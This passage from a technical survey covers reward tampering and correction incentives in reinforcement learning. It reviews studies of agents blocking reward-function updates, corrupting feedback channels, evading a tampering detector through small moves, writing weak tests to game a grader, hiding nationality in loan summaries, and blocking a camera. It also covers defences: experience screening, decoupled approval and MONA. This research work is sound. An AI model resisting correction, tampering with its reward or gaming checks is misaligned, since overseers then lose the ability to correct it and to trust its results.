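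A present-function agent's behavior depends on how it predicts its later actions. One version takes into account that a correction would change those actions, so its diagram still has a path from its present action through the later reward function and its later actions to its score. It foresees that after meeting the person it would gather diamonds, which its present function scores badly, so it avoids the person and keeps gathering rocks. The other version plans as if its present function would govern all its later actions, which removes that path. It is indifferent to being corrected, so it doesn't avoid the person, and when it passes them it gets the right reward function and gathers diamonds.

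Suppose a parent is about to install an update that penalizes noise after nine. The first kind of robot predicts that the update would stop it from running the dishwasher at night. That would leave fewer clean dishes, which is worse by its present standard, so it has a reason to block the update. The second kind has no reason to block the update, but it also has no reason to seek a correction or protect its reward function from accidents. For example, if its shortest route to a diamond crosses a switch that makes it value rocks instead, it will flip the switch on the way and start pushing rocks on the next step.

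The agent is indifferent to changes in its reward function only if that function affects the world solely through the agent's own actions. If other people or machines could read a robot's reward function, the robot might change it to convince them that it would cooperate. Developers may also produce either kind of agent without intending to, depending on the training algorithm. Everitt and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that Q-learning tends to produce indifferent agents, while some variants of SARSA, a related method, tend to produce agents that take later changes into account.

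### Protected feedback and believed states

Unlike an indifferent agent, an assistance-game agent prepares for corrections, because it treats the right reward function as a fixed fact and people's feedback as evidence about it. In the diagram, every path from feedback to reward runs through the agent's later actions, so the agent's only reason to influence feedback is to make it more informative. Such influence is usually welcome, although it could include interrogating somebody by force. The same holds for an agent that maximizes the reward function people would have given it if it had followed a default policy.

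The first agent will ignore a real correction if its model of people treats the correction as uninformative, and the second will ignore one that people wouldn't have made under the default policy. Everitt and colleagues suggest making such an agent indifferent to changes in its learning process. People could then replace a faulty process with one that always returns the present reward function.

These designs don't prevent an agent from corrupting its inputs. To prevent that, Everitt and colleagues recommend scoring the agent's beliefs about the world, as Hibbard's utilities do, instead of its observations. This works only if the reward function interprets those beliefs correctly. In a trained network, the beliefs are lists of numbers, so even an agent with no incentive to alter its own world model could seek out beliefs that the reward function misinterprets.

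### Screening each new experience

Opryshko and colleagues made the first practical test of present-function scoring in standard value-based reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to forecast the return from each action. Their method treats every new experience as a possible change to the agent. Before learning from it, the agent asks whether doing so would lead to behavior that looks worse by its present estimates:

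```
for each new experience:
    if its reward is close to what the reward model predicts:
        store it
    else:
        train copy A on the stored experiences
        train copy B on the stored experiences and the new one
        simulate both copies and score them by the present estimates
        if B scores at least as well as A, store the new experience
        otherwise discard it and restart the episode
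    train the real agent on the stored experiences
```

The agent scores each copy by adding up predicted rewards over a fixed number of simulated steps and using a value function to estimate the rewards after that. The predicted rewards come from a reward model fitted to the rewards the agent has observed. The agent does not update the reward model or the value function during the comparison. In the rocks and diamonds example, copy B learns from the +10 reward and starts pushing rocks. But the current reward model still rates rocks at −1, so B scores worse than A and the agent discards the experience.

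If each copy's estimated return is within $\varepsilon$ of its true return, measured by the reward the designers intended, the method guarantees that an experience that passes the check makes copy B worse than copy A by at most $2\varepsilon$. The check also never rejects an experience that would make B better by more than $2\varepsilon$. For example, let $\varepsilon$ be 3, and let the true returns be 50 for A and 43 for B. In the worst case, the agent estimates 47 for A and 46 for B, and it still rejects the experience. If B's true return were 45, the same errors would raise B's estimate to 48, and the agent would accept the experience.

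The guarantee covers one comparison, so small losses could add up over thousands of accepted experiences. It also holds only if the agent's estimates stay accurate for policies it has never followed, which is the hardest condition to meet.

Opryshko and colleagues tested the method on seven tasks, with ten training runs each. For comparison, the last column gives results for an agent without the check. Its reward model is frozen after the initial training, and the agent then learns from that model's predictions instead of observed rewards.

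| Task | Flaw in the observed reward | Frozen reward model, no check |
|---|---|---|
| Box moving | A tile pays +5 but tempts the agent to move a box the wrong way | Matches training on the true reward |
| Absent supervisor | The penalty for a shortcut depends on whether a supervisor is present | Performance collapses |
| Tomato watering | A bucket makes every tomato look watered | True performance falls |
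| Rocks and diamonds | A switch raises a rock to +10 | Matches |
| Robot arm | Holding the arm in a small region pays +50 | Matches |
| Four-legged robot | Hard impacts at speed trigger a false bonus | Matches |
| Running robot | A low front end at speed triggers a false bonus | Matches |

With the check, the agents performed about as well as agents trained on the true reward in all seven tasks, while ordinary learners exploited the flaws. But the frozen reward model alone was enough in five of them. The check therefore helped most clearly in the absent-supervisor task, and much of the protection in the other tasks came from a reward model that had learned from clean data.

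The main limitation is the need for clean initial data. In the grid tasks, the agents first trained in a version without the flaw. In the three robot tasks, data from random movement was enough, because random movement rarely triggered the bonus. Without initial training, the box-moving agent did no better than an ordinary learner. And if the first reward model already rewards the wrong thing, as it might after learning that the CoastRunners boat earns points for hitting targets, the check has no basis for rejecting updates that reinforce the mistake.

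In the tomato task, the method worked only when the researchers gave the agent a world model whose predictions the bucket couldn't distort. They also used the real environment's dynamics for scoring in most other tests, though a learned world model worked in box moving. The method also requires extra computation. Training took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long in the robot tasks, and a single check in rocks and diamonds used 15,000 trial updates.

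The evidence here includes the observed behavior of trained networks, not just a theoretical analysis of incentives. It also shows how the protection can fail. When the researchers increased the number of supervisors drawn in the grid from one to ten, a purely visual change, the agent detected harmful experiences less consistently because its reward model made errors on the unfamiliar scene. Checking after a single training update was also unreliable, because by the time the policy visibly changed, the agent's estimates already favored the new behavior.

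The check may also reject legitimate corrections, much like the agent that avoids the person in the grid. Suppose a robot's first reward model ignores noise, and a parent then penalizes it for running the dishwasher at ten. A copy that learned from the penalty would leave more dishes dirty, so the robot could discard the parent's feedback as harmful. Opryshko and colleagues acknowledge that a badly calibrated starting model can entrench bad preferences.

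### Asking about one action while taking another

Treating reward as evidence doesn't help if an agent can't cross-check it. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) imagine a house robot that short-circuits its reward sensor by standing in the shower. If it learns about the shower only while standing in it, it can't tell whether the shower is very valuable or the sensor is broken. They prove that the robot can learn the shower's true reward if it also gets information about the shower from other locations. For example, if at most one location gives false reports, a majority vote among three is enough.

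*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes a training method that separates the action an agent takes from the action it is rated on. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one and asks a supervisor to rate the other. Training then uses the rating to update the policy only on the rated action.

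Suppose a robot washes a pan half the time and otherwise presses a button that adds 10 to the next rating. A parent rates washing at 1 and pressing at 0. If the parent always rates what the robot has just done, washing is recorded as 1 and pressing as 10, so the robot learns to press. If the robot instead asks about an action chosen separately from the one it took, the button inflates half the ratings of each action. Washing then averages 6 and pressing averages 5, so the robot learns to wash.

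In a policy-gradient update, the observed rating multiplies $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(q\mid s)$, where $q$ is the action the agent asks about. This gradient averages to zero over actions sampled from the policy, so adding a bonus to the rating doesn't change the average update if the bonus doesn't depend on $q$.

Uesato and colleagues tested this in a simulated 3D world where agents collected apples. The distance between two blocks encoded the feedback, so an agent could corrupt it by pushing the blocks. The table gives results for the policy-gradient versions of the approval methods.

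| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Reward that the agent couldn't corrupt | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent in the last row had nothing to gain by moving the blocks, so its 6% was probably accidental, and decoupled approval did no worse. Most of the improvement over ordinary reinforcement learning came from using approval at all. The supervisor considers an action's later effects when approving it, so the agent can be trained to look only one step ahead, and it has no reason to seek out blocks to push. It still pushed blocks it met on the way to apples, but decoupling largely stopped this. The detector worked on an agent it hadn't been used to train, but an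 agent trained against it learned to move the blocks a little at a time and escaped detection in 46% of episodes.

The proof fails when an action specifically raises its own rating. For example, a robot that talked a parent into admiring button-pressing would get higher ratings whenever it asked about pressing buttons. The supervisor in the experiment was a network trained on the true reward, so the experiment doesn't show whether people could give such accurate approval. The agents avoided tampering in settings where they had been able to tamper during training. Uesato and colleagues leave open how the agents would generalize, for instance if safeguards prevented tampering throughout training and were then absent.

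### Short-horizon training with far-sighted approval

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, extend one-step approval to language models. They train each action to maximize

$$r^I(s,a)+r^A(s,a)$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's judgment of how useful the action will be later. Ordinary reinforcement learning also credits an action with the rewards that follow it. Without that credit, the diagram has no path from the action through later states to the reward being maximized, so training gives the agent no incentive to set up a trick now and profit from it later. The agent can still follow long plans, but only where the overseer can see the point of each step.

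In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The grader checked whether the tests were correct but not whether they covered the problem. With ordinary training, the model wrote simple tests that bad code could pass. With short-horizon training on the same rewards, it earned less reward, but its programs did better on separate high-quality tests.

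In another experiment, a model summarized a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then used only the summary to decide on the loan. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to signal nationality through the tone of the summary, describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. With short-horizon training, its score was about the highest possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality in an application didn't affect its decisions.

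A third experiment used a grid game in which an agent could block a camera and collect a reward twice. Agents trained with a long horizon learned to do this, while those trained one step at a time did not. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduced this difference with neural-network policies.

The method works only if the overseer judges whether a step looks sensible without seeing how it turns out. When Farquhar and colleagues instead based approval of each loan summary on the decision a frozen copy of the model then made, the hidden signals returned, because they influenced the copy too. Judging steps without seeing their results lowers performance, since an overseer won't approve a brilliant move that no human understands, and Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend the method for current systems. The method also doesn't stop tricks that need only one step, such as flattering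 a user or hard-coding the answers to known tests.

Farquhar and colleagues state that removing the incentive from training doesn't guarantee that the behavior won't occur. A policy might happen to learn the first step of a trick because that step also earns approval. It might also have acquired a long-term goal elsewhere, such as in pretraining. Short-horizon training doesn't give such a policy a new reason to scheme, but it doesn't penalize a scheme if the overseer approves of every step.
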